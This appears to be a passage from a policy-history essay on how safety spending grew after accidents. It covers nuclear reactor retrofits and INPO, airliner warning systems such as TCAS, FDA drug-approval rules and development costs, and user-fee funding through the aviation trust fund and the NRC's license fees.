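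Reactor owners had good reason to pay for one another's safety, because one company's accident had just led to shutdowns and retrofits for all of them, and a second accident might have closed the industry. They also hoped that policing themselves would persuade the NRC to write fewer rules. Unlike the airlines that opened the Newark control center, the nuclear industry could make everyone cooperate, partly because its mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

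The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a company or shut down a reactor. It keeps its ratings confidential, but at a private annual meeting utility executives see how their plants compare, which embarrasses those at the bottom. If a plant still doesn't improve, INPO can go to the company's board.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry group, had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility, and the utility's top executives soon left. I take this as evidence that peer pressure works much better when a regulator has already shut the plant.

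### Whether reactors became safer

Researchers judge whether all this helped by looking at failures less serious than core melts. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned outages, most of which begin with an emergency shutdown. Each emergency shutdown puts heavy stress on equipment and is another occasion on which safety systems could fail.

One study covered 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. A simple count of outages would be misleading, since a reactor closed for a retrofit can't have one. The study therefore estimated the risk of an outage at each moment while a reactor was running, and adjusted for the time since it had refueled and the length of its previous outage. Compared with 1976 to 1979, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980 to 1985 and 49 percent lower in 1986 to 1991.

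The improvement sped up in the reactors' second decade of operation, about when the training and new equipment should have begun to have an effect. Growing staff experience probably doesn't fully explain this, because people usually learn fastest when a plant is new. The gains were also largest at the riskiest reactors, where regulators had most reason to press for them. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest.

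David and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the reforms caused the improvement. They also acknowledge that, by their measure, the reactor with the lowest outage risk of all 47 before the accident was Three Mile Island Unit 1. Unit 1 had the same valve flaw as its twin, the reactor that melted.

Better training is the most plausible cause of the gains. Training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, while the number of operating plants grew 66 percent. If staff numbers are a fair guide to cost, the elasticity of training spending with respect to the number of plants was about 4. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The 27 reactors with clear improvements together saved about $48 million a year on replacement power, which offset some of the spending.

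Other purchases did little for safety. Plants had to install equipment to sample coolant after an accident, which cost two of the reactors in the Oak Ridge case studies $5.8 million and $4.8 million. In 2000 the NRC began letting owners remove these systems, because operators would get the information sooner from other instruments. In 2003 it also dropped its requirement for hydrogen recombiners, devices that remove hydrogen too slowly to help much in a severe accident.

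The evacuation rule is harder to judge. New York State refused to help plan evacuations for the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the area. The utility gave up the plant, which had cost nearly $6 billion. That removed the risk of an accident there, but many nuclear engineers thought the risk had been small.

In 1988 the NRC introduced procedures to limit retrofits. Unless a change was necessary for adequate protection, the staff had to show that it would make plants substantially safer and that the benefit justified the cost. The Energy Information Administration found that operating costs leveled off around then, but mainly because replacement power had become cheaper, so owners had less reason to spend money to keep reactors running.

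### Why Chernobyl led to fewer American retrofits

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island, but it led to very few changes at American utilities. The Soviet reactor could surge in power when its cooling water boiled away, and it had no containment building like those in the United States. Investigating it therefore revealed few defects that American owners could fix in their own reactors. The NRC concluded that its rules needed no immediate changes.

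Soviet engineers altered the control rods and the fuel in the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type to fix defects. In an unusual arrangement for a retrofit, Western governments later helped pay for safety work on Soviet-designed plants in Eastern Europe, because their own citizens would be exposed to any fallout.

Distance from Chernobyl, as well as reactor design, affected how countries responded to the accident. Its radioactivity spread over much of Europe but posed no danger to the United States. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990. West Germany's safety advisers recommended filtered vents, which let steam out of an overheated containment building while trapping most of the radioactivity. Sweden had already begun installing them because of Three Mile Island. American regulators were studying the same danger, but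 in 1989 they asked only for stronger vents, without filters, at one group of boiling-water reactors.

The political reaction to Chernobyl still cost some American plant owners money. In a May 1986 poll, 78 percent of respondents opposed building more nuclear plants. Largely because of the accident, the governor of Massachusetts refused to help plan for emergencies at the Seabrook plant, just across the state line.

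### Spending after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima plant, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The lessons of this accident were easier for American regulators to apply, because 23 American reactors had the same type of containment and any reactor could, in principle, lose all its power.

The table shows roughly what utilities spent on the changes that followed. I converted the French and Japanese figures to dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

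| Country | Total | Per reactor | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4 billion | $40 million | portable pumps and generators, stronger vents, gauges for fuel pools |
| France | €10 billion ($13 billion) | $220 million | an extra protected diesel generator for each reactor, emergency water supplies, a rapid-response team |
| Japan | over ¥5 trillion ($47 billion) by about 2020 | $1.4 billion | sea walls, earthquake reinforcement, filtered vents, backup control rooms |

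These totals are not strictly comparable. About half of the French total was for work the utility EDF had already planned, and the Japanese average covers only the 33 or so reactors that owners had not decided to scrap. Japan also has worse earthquakes and tsunamis than most of France or the United States.

Even so, the differences are too large for accounting or geology to explain entirely. American reactors kept running while their owners bought equipment, most of which had to be in place by the end of 2016. Japan created a new regulator in 2012, and no reactor could restart until it met the new rules. Japanese owners therefore had a strong reason to agree to expensive demands, because every idle month added to their costs. In fiscal 2013, Japan spent about ¥3.6 trillion extra on fuel to replace nuclear power. At that rate, a year and a half of idle reactors cost more than all the retrofits.

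Idle plants also make it hard to say what the retrofits achieved. The owner of the Hamaoka plant built a 22-meter-high sea wall, but the reactors behind it had not restarted by 2025. The wall may protect the used fuel stored there, but that is a much smaller benefit than protecting a running reactor.

In the United States, NRC staff recommended filtered vents at about $15 million per reactor, although their own cost-benefit analysis did not support the expense. They argued that the analysis left out too much, including the disruption from contaminated land. The commissioners declined to order filters. Critics of the portable equipment doubted that workers could connect it in time after a major flood or earthquake. The industry replied that the equipment would help in many emergencies, including ones nobody had predicted.

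The $4 billion added little to the cost of American nuclear power, about $1 per megawatt-hour when spread over five years. The average cost of generating that power fell nearly 40 percent between 2012 and 2023, to $31.76 per megawatt-hour, according to *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association.

### Warning devices in airliners

In aviation, the fix has often existed before the accident that led regulators to require it. Retrofits are also cheaper for aircraft than for reactors, because airlines can install new equipment during scheduled maintenance and one design fits hundreds of identical aircraft.

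| Device | Working version | Accident | US order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning | about 1970 | TWA jet hits a Virginia mountain, December 1974 (92 dead) | December 1974 | December 1975 |
| Collision avoidance (TCAS II) | early 1980s | Cerritos, August 1986 (82 dead) | law in December 1987, FAA rule in January 1989 | end of 1991, later 1993 |
| Terrain warning that looks ahead | about 1996 | American Airlines jet hits a mountain near Cali, Colombia, December 1995 (159 dead) | March 2000 | March 2005 |

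A ground-proximity warning system uses radio altimeter readings to detect when the ground is rising toward an aircraft too quickly. The engineer Don Bateman had developed it in the late 1960s, and some airlines had begun installing it voluntarily. Because the device was already on the market, the FAA was able to order it for all large airliners within weeks of the Virginia crash, long before investigators had finished their report.

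Crashes into terrain became much rarer among large American airliners after 1975, partly because of a warning system that the FAA gave controllers at around the same time. Early versions of the separate cockpit warning device gave enough false alarms that pilots sometimes distrusted them. The device also measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so it could not detect a cliff ahead. At Cali it gave the crew only about 12 seconds of warning. The newer version compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, and American Airlines decided to install it before the FAA required it.

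Collision avoidance took much longer. Engineers had worked on it since the 1950s, and a collision over San Diego in 1978 killed 144 people but did not lead to a mandate. The FAA chose the TCAS design in 1981, and an airline tested a prototype soon afterward. TCAS sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the replies to calculate how soon a collision could occur, and issues instructions to climb or descend. An airline that bought a collision avoidance system early would have risked choosing one that the FAA later rejected.

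In August 1986, a small Piper flew into the path of an Aeromexico jet over Cerritos, near Los Angeles. Congress then required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats. By a rough estimate, equipping some 4,000 airliners at about $150,000 each would have cost around $600 million, less than 1 percent of American airlines' revenue in a single year. Ground-proximity units were simpler, and equipping the fleet with them probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

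TCAS alone would not have been enough at Cerritos, because the Piper's transponder did not report its altitude. The device could have alerted the jet's pilots to traffic but could not have issued advisories to climb or descend. The FAA therefore also required altitude-reporting transponders for most aircraft near the busiest airports, so private pilots had to pay part of the cost. Many objected to paying for the airlines' protection.

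Controllers complained in the early 1990s that TCAS was issuing commands for unnecessary maneuvers, and engineers had to revise its software. Today few people in aviation doubt that it prevents collisions between airliners at cruising altitude. It does less near the ground, where it stops giving climb and descend commands because a sudden maneuver could cause a crash. In the 2025 collision over the Potomac, the airliner's crew got a traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact, but they were too low for TCAS to issue a climb or descend command.

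## Proof of safety before sale and the cost of developing a drug

The FDA has to approve each new drug before it goes on sale, so a company that wants to bring out twice as many drugs has to run about twice as many sets of tests. Spending on tests therefore grows about in proportion to the number of new drugs (an elasticity of about 1), even if no further accident occurs. It grows faster than the number of drugs (an elasticity above 1) if regulators also start asking for more evidence about each one.

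The number of patients has much less effect on the cost of developing a drug, because a drug for ten million people needs roughly the same tests as a drug for ten thousand. Like a shared design improvement in aircraft, proof of safety before sale is therefore paid for once and protects every later user.

### From labels to proof of safety

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with an antitoxin made from horses' blood. The St. Louis health department made its own supply, and one of its horses had tetanus. Thirteen children who received the antitoxin died of tetanus, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, and nine more children died in similar circumstances in Camden, New Jersey. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required makers of vaccines and antitoxins, but not makers of ordinary drugs, to hold a federal license and admit inspectors.

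The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered drugs, but it mainly regulated their labels. A company had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and cocaine, and couldn't lie about what was in the bottle, but it didn't have to test anything. Swann (1998), a historian at the FDA, writes that in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act didn't apply to false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress tried to fix this the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud people.

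In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections that doctors were already using as tablets and powder. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the product's flavor, appearance and smell but didn't test it on animals. The product killed 105 patients, many of them children, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize the product because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

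An animal test would have cost Massengill very little. Larger drug companies already had laboratories that ran such tests, and the American Medical Association had been evaluating drugs for doctors since 1905. A legal requirement therefore raised costs most for companies that had not been testing their drugs.

A bill to replace the 1906 act had stalled in Congress until the deaths hastened its passage, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The company could then sell the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. Companies sent in 2,752 applications by 1940, and the agency approved 1,782 of them, according to the FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present*.

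### An agency that grew before thalidomide

The FDA's staff did not keep up with the drug industry after the war. Mintener (1955), an assistant secretary in the department that oversaw the agency, reported in *The Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA had about 800 enforcement staff, only about 200 of whom could do inspections. In 1954 its inspectors visited about 10 percent of the 96,000 plants and warehouses that handled food, drugs or cosmetics.

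This mismatch led to a study of the agency by a committee of 14 citizens. On June 30, 1955, the committee recommended expanding the FDA three- or fourfold over the next five to ten years, and Congress more or less did so. Representative John Fogarty chaired the House subcommittee that set the FDA's budget. In June 1961, a year before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, he said in *Keynote Address of Honorable John E. Fogarty* (Fogarty, 1961) that Congress had appropriated $5.6 million for 1952 and was considering $23.6 million for 1962.

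| Year | FDA staff | Appropriation | New drug applications received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 239 inspectors and chemists in the field | | not yet required |
| 1954 | under 1,000 in total | about $5 million | 432 |
| 1962 | | $23.6 million (proposed) | 282 |
| 1965 | almost 4,000 in total | over $50 million | 203 |

Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the FDA's appropriation rose to about 3.7 times its 1952 level in ten years. In current dollars, it grew by 320 percent while the American economy grew by roughly 60 percent, which gives an elasticity of about 3. The whole economy is a reasonable comparison because the FDA oversaw more than a quarter of the country's trade in consumer goods.

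The number of drug applications can't explain the increase, because it fell from an average of 327 a year in 1950 to 1952 to 304 a year in 1960 to 1962. Congress had given the agency new duties over pesticide residues in 1954, food additives in 1958 and color additives in 1960, and Fogarty talked as much about chemicals in food as about medicines. As with airliners in 1956, new technology seems to have mattered more than the number of things to inspect. Accidents probably played some part too. In the spring of 1955 a faulty batch of polio vaccine paralyzed about 200 people. Another agency was responsible for vaccines, but this can only have helped the committee's case.

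### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1957 a German company began selling the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies outside the United States. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell the drug. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly returned it with questions before the deadline. The company was still waiting for approval when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

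The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the American market, but it put few limits on testing. Richardson-Merrell had distributed about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 births affected by the drug in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs that barely worked. In his 1961 speech, Fogarty had already listed proof of effectiveness, controls on drug factories and mandatory reports of injuries among the changes the FDA wanted. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed such a law without the thalidomide disaster.

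The 1962 amendments required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a new drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to send the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trials. Patients had to give informed consent. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA hadn't finished reviewing it in time.

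Applications averaged 358 a year from 1957 to 1961 and 95 a year from 1968 to 1971, but they became far longer, and some ran to hundreds of volumes. The average time from application to approval rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

The FDA's budget jumped as well. Peltzman calculated that it grew 6.6 percent a year after inflation from 1947 to 1962, 18 percent a year in the next two years, and 4.4 percent a year from 1964 to 1970. Figures in Grabowski and colleagues' study imply that sales of prescription drugs rose from about $2.0 billion in 1961 to $4.4 billion in 1971, or nearly 5 percent a year after inflation. With respect to drug sales, the budget's elasticity was therefore around 3.5 just after the amendments and slightly below 1 afterward. (This is rough, since much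 of the budget went to food.)

The amendments added far more to companies' spending than to the FDA's budget. By 1970 that budget was $7 million to $15 million higher than it would have been without the amendments, depending on which earlier trend one extends. Peltzman also estimated that from 1963 to 1969 companies spent $13.4 million on research for each new drug or its equivalent, compared with $6.9 million if the law had stayed the same. They introduced the equivalent of about 36 such drugs a year, so the extra development cost was roughly $235 million a year. For every dollar Congress added to the agency's budget, companies spent an extra $16 to $34.

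By the same estimate, companies would have spent about half of the $13.4 million anyway. They were already running trials in the 1950s, and they dropped about two of every three drugs that reached human testing, although no general rule yet required proof that a drug worked. (Antibiotics were an exception. Congress had required certification of penicillin's safety and effectiveness in 1945, according to *Significant Dates in Food and Drug Law History*, and later extended the rule to others.)

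### Peltzman's case against the amendments

Peltzman, then an economist at UCLA, wanted to know whether patients had gained from the new law. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. When he extended the equation past 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. He concluded that the amendments had caused the entire drop.

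Fewer new drugs might still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing ineffective drugs as they gained experience with them, so if many drugs from before 1962 were ineffective, their sales should have fallen. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after introduction. He therefore put the savings from keeping ineffective drugs off the market well below the value of the good drugs that patients never got. On balance, he found, the amendments cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

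Peltzman's weakest assumption is about what doctors learn from prescribing a drug. Many illnesses get better by themselves, and patients often feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so a doctor with a few dozen patients can easily prescribe a useless drug for years without realizing it. The amendments also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman acknowledged mostly leaving out of his estimates of waste.

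Even the size of the drop is uncertain. Peltzman's figure of 61 percent relies on counts from a private firm, Paul de Haen. The FDA's list shows a drop of 30 percent, from an average of 19 new molecular entities a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 13 a year between 1963 and 1970. But sales figures support a large decline. Grabowski and colleagues found that drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales in 1961, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up 5.5 percent in 1971.

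Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his equation couldn't explain. Companies might have already made the easy discoveries by 1962. Thalidomide probably made both companies and doctors more cautious, and better toxicity tests would have raised costs whatever the law required. To separate these causes, the economists looked at Britain, which suffered directly from thalidomide but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

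Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If everything except the law affected both countries equally, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More careful versions of the calculation gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. The comparison may understate the effect, because British companies also had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. However, the British data include only two years before the change. This still seems the best evidence from the period, and it supports the view that the law had a large effect, but not Peltzman's claim that the law explains everything.

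### The cost of an approved drug

In an early estimate, the Merck scientist Lewis Sarett put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. Joseph DiMasi, an economist at Tufts University, and his colleagues published the best-known later figures in *Cost of Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1991), *The Price of Innovation* (2003) and *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016).

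| Published | Money actually spent | Capitalized cost | Share of drugs entering human trials that won approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 (1987 dollars) | $114 million | $231 million | 23% |
| 2003 (2000 dollars) | $403 million | $802 million | 21.5% |
| 2016 (2013 dollars) | $1,395 million | $2,558 million | 11.8% |

Both money columns include spending on drugs that failed. If testing a candidate costs $20 million on average and one in five wins approval, companies spend $100 million per approved drug. If only one in ten wins approval, they spend $200 million, even though testing each candidate costs the same. Between the 2003 and 2016 studies, spending per approved drug rose about 2.6-fold after inflation. The lower success rate alone would account for a 1.8-fold increase, or about 60 percent of the rise in logarithmic terms.

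Capitalized cost also includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. A dollar spent *t* years before approval counts as (1 + *r*)^*t* dollars, where *r* is the yearly return investors require. DiMasi and his colleagues used 10.5 percent in the 2016 study, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This forgone return made up $1,163 million, or 45 percent, of the total.

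Critics have several objections to these estimates. The data come from about ten large companies that volunteered them in confidence, so outsiders can't check them, and the Tufts center received money from the industry. The studies cover drugs that companies discovered themselves, which leaves out some cheaper routes, such as buying a promising compound from a university. Companies can also deduct research costs from their taxes. Some critics object to counting the cost of capital, since companies don't actually spend that money. It should be counted when deciding whether a company should invest in a drug, because investors do give up other returns, but the money actually spent is the right measure of safety spending.

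*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) found lower costs, using public financial reports for 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018. The median capitalized cost was $985 million and the mean was $1.3 billion. Small companies are more likely to have such reports for a single drug, so this sample probably overrepresents them. The average cost of developing a drug could plausibly be anywhere from $1 billion to $2.6 billion, but all of these figures are many times Sarett's figure for 1972, even after adjusting for inflation.

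The increase also began before the 1962 amendments. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, divided the number of new drugs by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. From 1950 to 2010, the number of drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, so the cost per drug rose about 8 percent a year and was roughly 80 times higher by 2010.

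One law can't explain such a steady trend. Scannell and his coauthors think regulators contributed by tightening their demands after each discovery of harm and rarely loosening them. They also blame competition from old drugs, since a new ulcer medicine, for example, has to beat excellent ones that are now cheap generics. They think companies also added staff and projects too freely, and relied too much on laboratory screening that predicts poorly what will work in people. The paper doesn't say how much each cause contributed, so the 80-fold increase can't be used to work out the cost of regulation.

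The decline has since stopped. The FDA's list shows about 22 new molecular entities a year from 2005 to 2010 and about 49 a year from 2017 to 2022, and by 2020 Scannell and others were reporting that output per research dollar had begun to rise. Even so, companies spent about a quarter of their net revenue on research in 2019, nearly twice the share in 2000, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Research spending therefore grew with an elasticity well above 1 relative to revenue, although much of it went to finding drugs rather than testing their safety.

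### How much of a trial is safety spending

Companies usually test drugs on people in three phases. In phase 1, they give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find out what dose people can tolerate. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works in patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients to measure its benefit and detect side effects.

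DiMasi's 2016 study gives average costs of $25 million, $59 million and $255 million for the three phases of human trials. Many more drugs enter phase 1 than phase 3, so once failures are included, phase 1 accounts for about $214 million of the $965 million that companies spend on these trials per approved drug. Counting only phase 1 underestimates safety spending, because companies also test for harm in animals and look for side effects in the later phases. The full $965 million is too high an estimate, since phase 3 trials are done largely to show that the drug works.

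Proof that a drug works is partly a safety measure. Mintener said in 1955 that an ineffective drug may be unsafe if people use it for a serious illness. Someone who takes a useless drug for pneumonia can die when they would have recovered with penicillin, while a useless cold remedy mostly wastes money. Whether a company's spending on phase 3 counts "mainly" as safety spending therefore depends on the disease.

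Trials are also much better at finding common side effects than rare ones. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in *n*, a company has to test about 3*n* patients. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably find a side effect that affects one in 1,000. If the side effect affects one in 10,000, the trial has only about a 26 percent chance of finding even one case, and if ten million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them will suffer it. Side effects that look like common illnesses are even harder to detect, as with the heart attacks that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx. The comparison with a shared design fails here because the harm missed in testing grows with the number of patients who take the drug.

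### Lives lost to delay

Besides costing money, testing delays drugs that could save lives. If a drug would save 3,000 lives a year, the extra 20 months that the FDA's reviews took by the late 1960s would lead to about 5,000 deaths. Those victims are hard to identify because they die of a disease they already had. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide know what happened, and so does the official who approved the drug. Regulators therefore have a stronger personal reason to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one.

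In the early 1970s William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and found that Britain usually got new ones first. For example, he estimated that practolol, a heart drug that was sold in Britain but not approved by the FDA, could save 10,000 American heart attack patients a year.

Then British doctors found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, sometimes fatally. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975, five years after it went on sale, and it never reached the American market. But Wardell was right about the benefit of such drugs. In 1981 the FDA approved a related drug, timolol, for heart attack survivors, after a large Norwegian trial found that it sharply reduced deaths.

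## Fees that tie safety budgets to industry activity

User fees are charges on companies or customers that fund a regulator or a safety service. Airline passengers have paid one since 1970, and reactor owners have paid them on a large scale since the 1980s. Drug companies lost sales and patients went without treatment during long FDA reviews, and in 1992 the companies agreed to pay the agency to work faster.

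User fees can make safety funding grow automatically with an industry, depending on how Congress sets them. A fixed charge per flight has an elasticity of 1, so revenue doubles when flights double. Revenue from a percentage of the ticket price grows more slowly than flights if fares fall. If Congress instead sets the agency's budget first and divides the bill among the companies, industry growth reduces each company's share without raising the budget.

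### The aviation trust fund

In the ten years to mid-1969, the number of aircraft handled by federal control centers rose 111 percent, according to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. In the 1960s, Congress had voted an average of $93 million a year for airway equipment. In *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Improvements in the Air Transportation System*, Nixon (1969) asked for about $250 million a year and proposed that users pay for it on a "pay-as-we-grow" basis.

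Nixon's message is about congestion and mentions no accident. Two midair collisions in 1967 had killed 108 people and probably added some pressure, but traffic alone was reason enough for the government to act. President Johnson had already proposed higher aviation taxes in May 1968. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Legislative History of the Airport And Airway Development Act of 1970*, Senator Monroney, who had introduced the 1958 aviation bill, refused to support them without a trust fund to hold the money.

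Congress created the Airport and Airway Trust Fund in May 1970. To finance it, Congress raised the tax on domestic tickets from 5 to 8 percent and added charges on international departures, air freight and fuel for private flying. *The Status of the Airport and Airway Trust Fund* (Dayton 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that the income was meant to rise with use of the aviation system.

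Congress and the Nixon administration immediately disagreed about how to spend the money. The administration wanted to spend less than the legal minimum on airports and equipment and to pay about 70 percent of the FAA's operating costs from the fund. Congress responded in November 1971 by barring the fund from paying for operations. It lifted the ban in 1976 but limited how much the fund could pay. As a result, general taxes paid most of controllers' salaries for years, even though controllers are part of the safety system.

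Fischer and Kirk give the spending that followed, in current dollars. The last column covers the FAA's whole budget, including airport grants.

| Fiscal year | Operations ($ million) | Equipment ($ million) | Share of FAA budget from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1,026 | 238 | 20% |
| 1980 | 2,170 | 293 | 43% |
| 1982 | 2,292 | 261 | 52% |
| 1988 | 3,184 | 1,108 | 59% |
| 1992 | 4,360 | 2,409 | 75% |
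| 1996 | 4,643 | 1,855 | 70% |
| 1998 | 5,337 | 1,901 | 62% |

After inflation, spending on operations and equipment together rose about 42 percent from 1971 to 1998, while the number of airline passengers grew to roughly 3.5 times its 1971 level. The elasticity of spending was therefore about 0.3 relative to passengers, and about 0.5 relative to aircraft handled, which roughly doubled. Spending on air traffic control had kept closer pace with passenger traffic between 1950 and 1961, when there was no trust fund.

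Part of the reason is that the ticket tax was a percentage of the fare, and fares fell after deregulation. The rate was 8 percent in both 1972 and 1988, but over those years revenue from the tax rose about 90 percent after inflation, while passenger numbers rose about 140 percent.

The bigger reason is that Congress didn't spend all the money the fund took in. Equipment spending fell about 40 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1980, while passenger numbers rose about 70 percent. By the end of 1980 the fund had an uncommitted balance of $3.8 billion, enough for 13 years of equipment spending at that year's rate. Spending jumped after Congress approved a modernization program in 1982, but technical problems delayed the work, and the uncommitted balance reached $5.8 billion in 1988.

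Airlines and some members of Congress saw the unspent balance as hoarding. Dayton disagreed, because the taxes had never covered the full cost of serving private users. The FAA attributed about 85 percent of its costs to those users, and on that basis general taxpayers had subsidized them by $17 billion since the fund began. He is right about who paid, but the balance shows that the law had tied only the fund's income to traffic, not its spending. Congress also had a reason to leave the money unspent, since every unspent dollar made the federal deficit smaller.

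In 1987 Congress tried to remove that incentive with a law that would cut most aviation taxes by half in 1990 if Congress provided less than 85 percent of the capital funds it had authorized for 1988 and 1989. Congress prevented the cut and instead raised the ticket tax to 10 percent in 1990, with the extra revenue going to the general budget through 1992, according to GAO's *Whether the Airport and Airway Trust Fund was created solely to finance aviation infrastructure* (1999).

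### When the aviation taxes lapsed

The fund's surplus proved useful when Congress failed to renew the taxes. In October 1980 the ticket tax fell back to 5 percent, and its proceeds went to the general budget. Over the next two years, $2.2 billion in aviation taxes bypassed the fund, but the FAA kept spending from the surplus.

The taxes expired again on December 31, 1995, and Congress didn't restore them until the following August. The fund's tax revenue fell from $6.4 billion in fiscal 1995 to $2.4 billion in 1996, yet equipment spending fell only about 5 percent. However, the fund had little money left to absorb a longer lapse. GAO's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund* (1996) reported that the fund would have had $5.3 billion uncommitted at the end of the fiscal year if the taxes hadn't lapsed, but only $600 million with no further tax receipts.

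Another lapse, in July 2011, cost the fund $25 million to $30 million a day, according to AviationPros' *Airport and Airway Trust Fund Uncommitted Balance at Dangerously Low Level* (2011). In 2020 Congress suspended most of the taxes to help airlines during the pandemic. Revenue would have fallen anyway because passenger numbers had collapsed, but the FAA still needed most of its controllers, so general taxpayers covered the gap. Income tied to traffic falls when traffic does, while many safety costs stay the same.

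In 2025 passengers paid 7.5 percent of a domestic fare in tax, plus $5.20 per flight segment. Congress introduced the segment charge in 1997, partly because a 20-seat aircraft needs about as much attention from controllers as a 200-seat one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) points out that airlines pay no tax on baggage fees, which brought them about $7.27 billion in 2024. Taxing those fees at the 7.5 percent rate would have raised another $545 million.

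The fund now pays for almost the whole agency. In the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, it covers $13.6 billion of the $14.2 billion requested for operations. But the $12.5 billion that Congress provided for air traffic control after the Potomac collision came from general revenue. Congress must still approve spending from the fund. During the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, controllers worked without pay and the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights, even though the fund had billions of dollars in cash.

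### Nuclear license fees

Reactor owners pay the NRC a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend reviewing their applications or inspecting their plants. They also pay an annual fee, recently around $5 million per reactor, toward costs that the NRC can't charge to a particular company.

Congress created this system to reduce the federal deficit, not in response to an accident. It told the NRC to collect annual charges and recover up to a third of its budget. President Reagan signed the law on April 7, 1986, 19 days before the Chernobyl explosion. Another deficit-reduction law raised the target to about 100 percent in 1990, and Congress lowered it to 90 percent between 2001 and 2005. Since fiscal 2021 the NRC has had to recover nearly all of its budget, except for certain activities such as preparing rules for new types of reactors.

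The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its annual fees to cover its budget, whereas revenue from aviation taxes rises and falls with traffic. Each year Congress decides what the NRC may spend. The agency subtracts what it expects to earn from hourly charges and divides most of the rest among its license holders. If 100 reactors share a bill of $500 million, each pays $5 million. If ten close and the bill stays the same, the other 90 pay about $5.6 million each. Owners then have a financial reason to press for a smaller agency, even if their own reactors need as much inspection as before.

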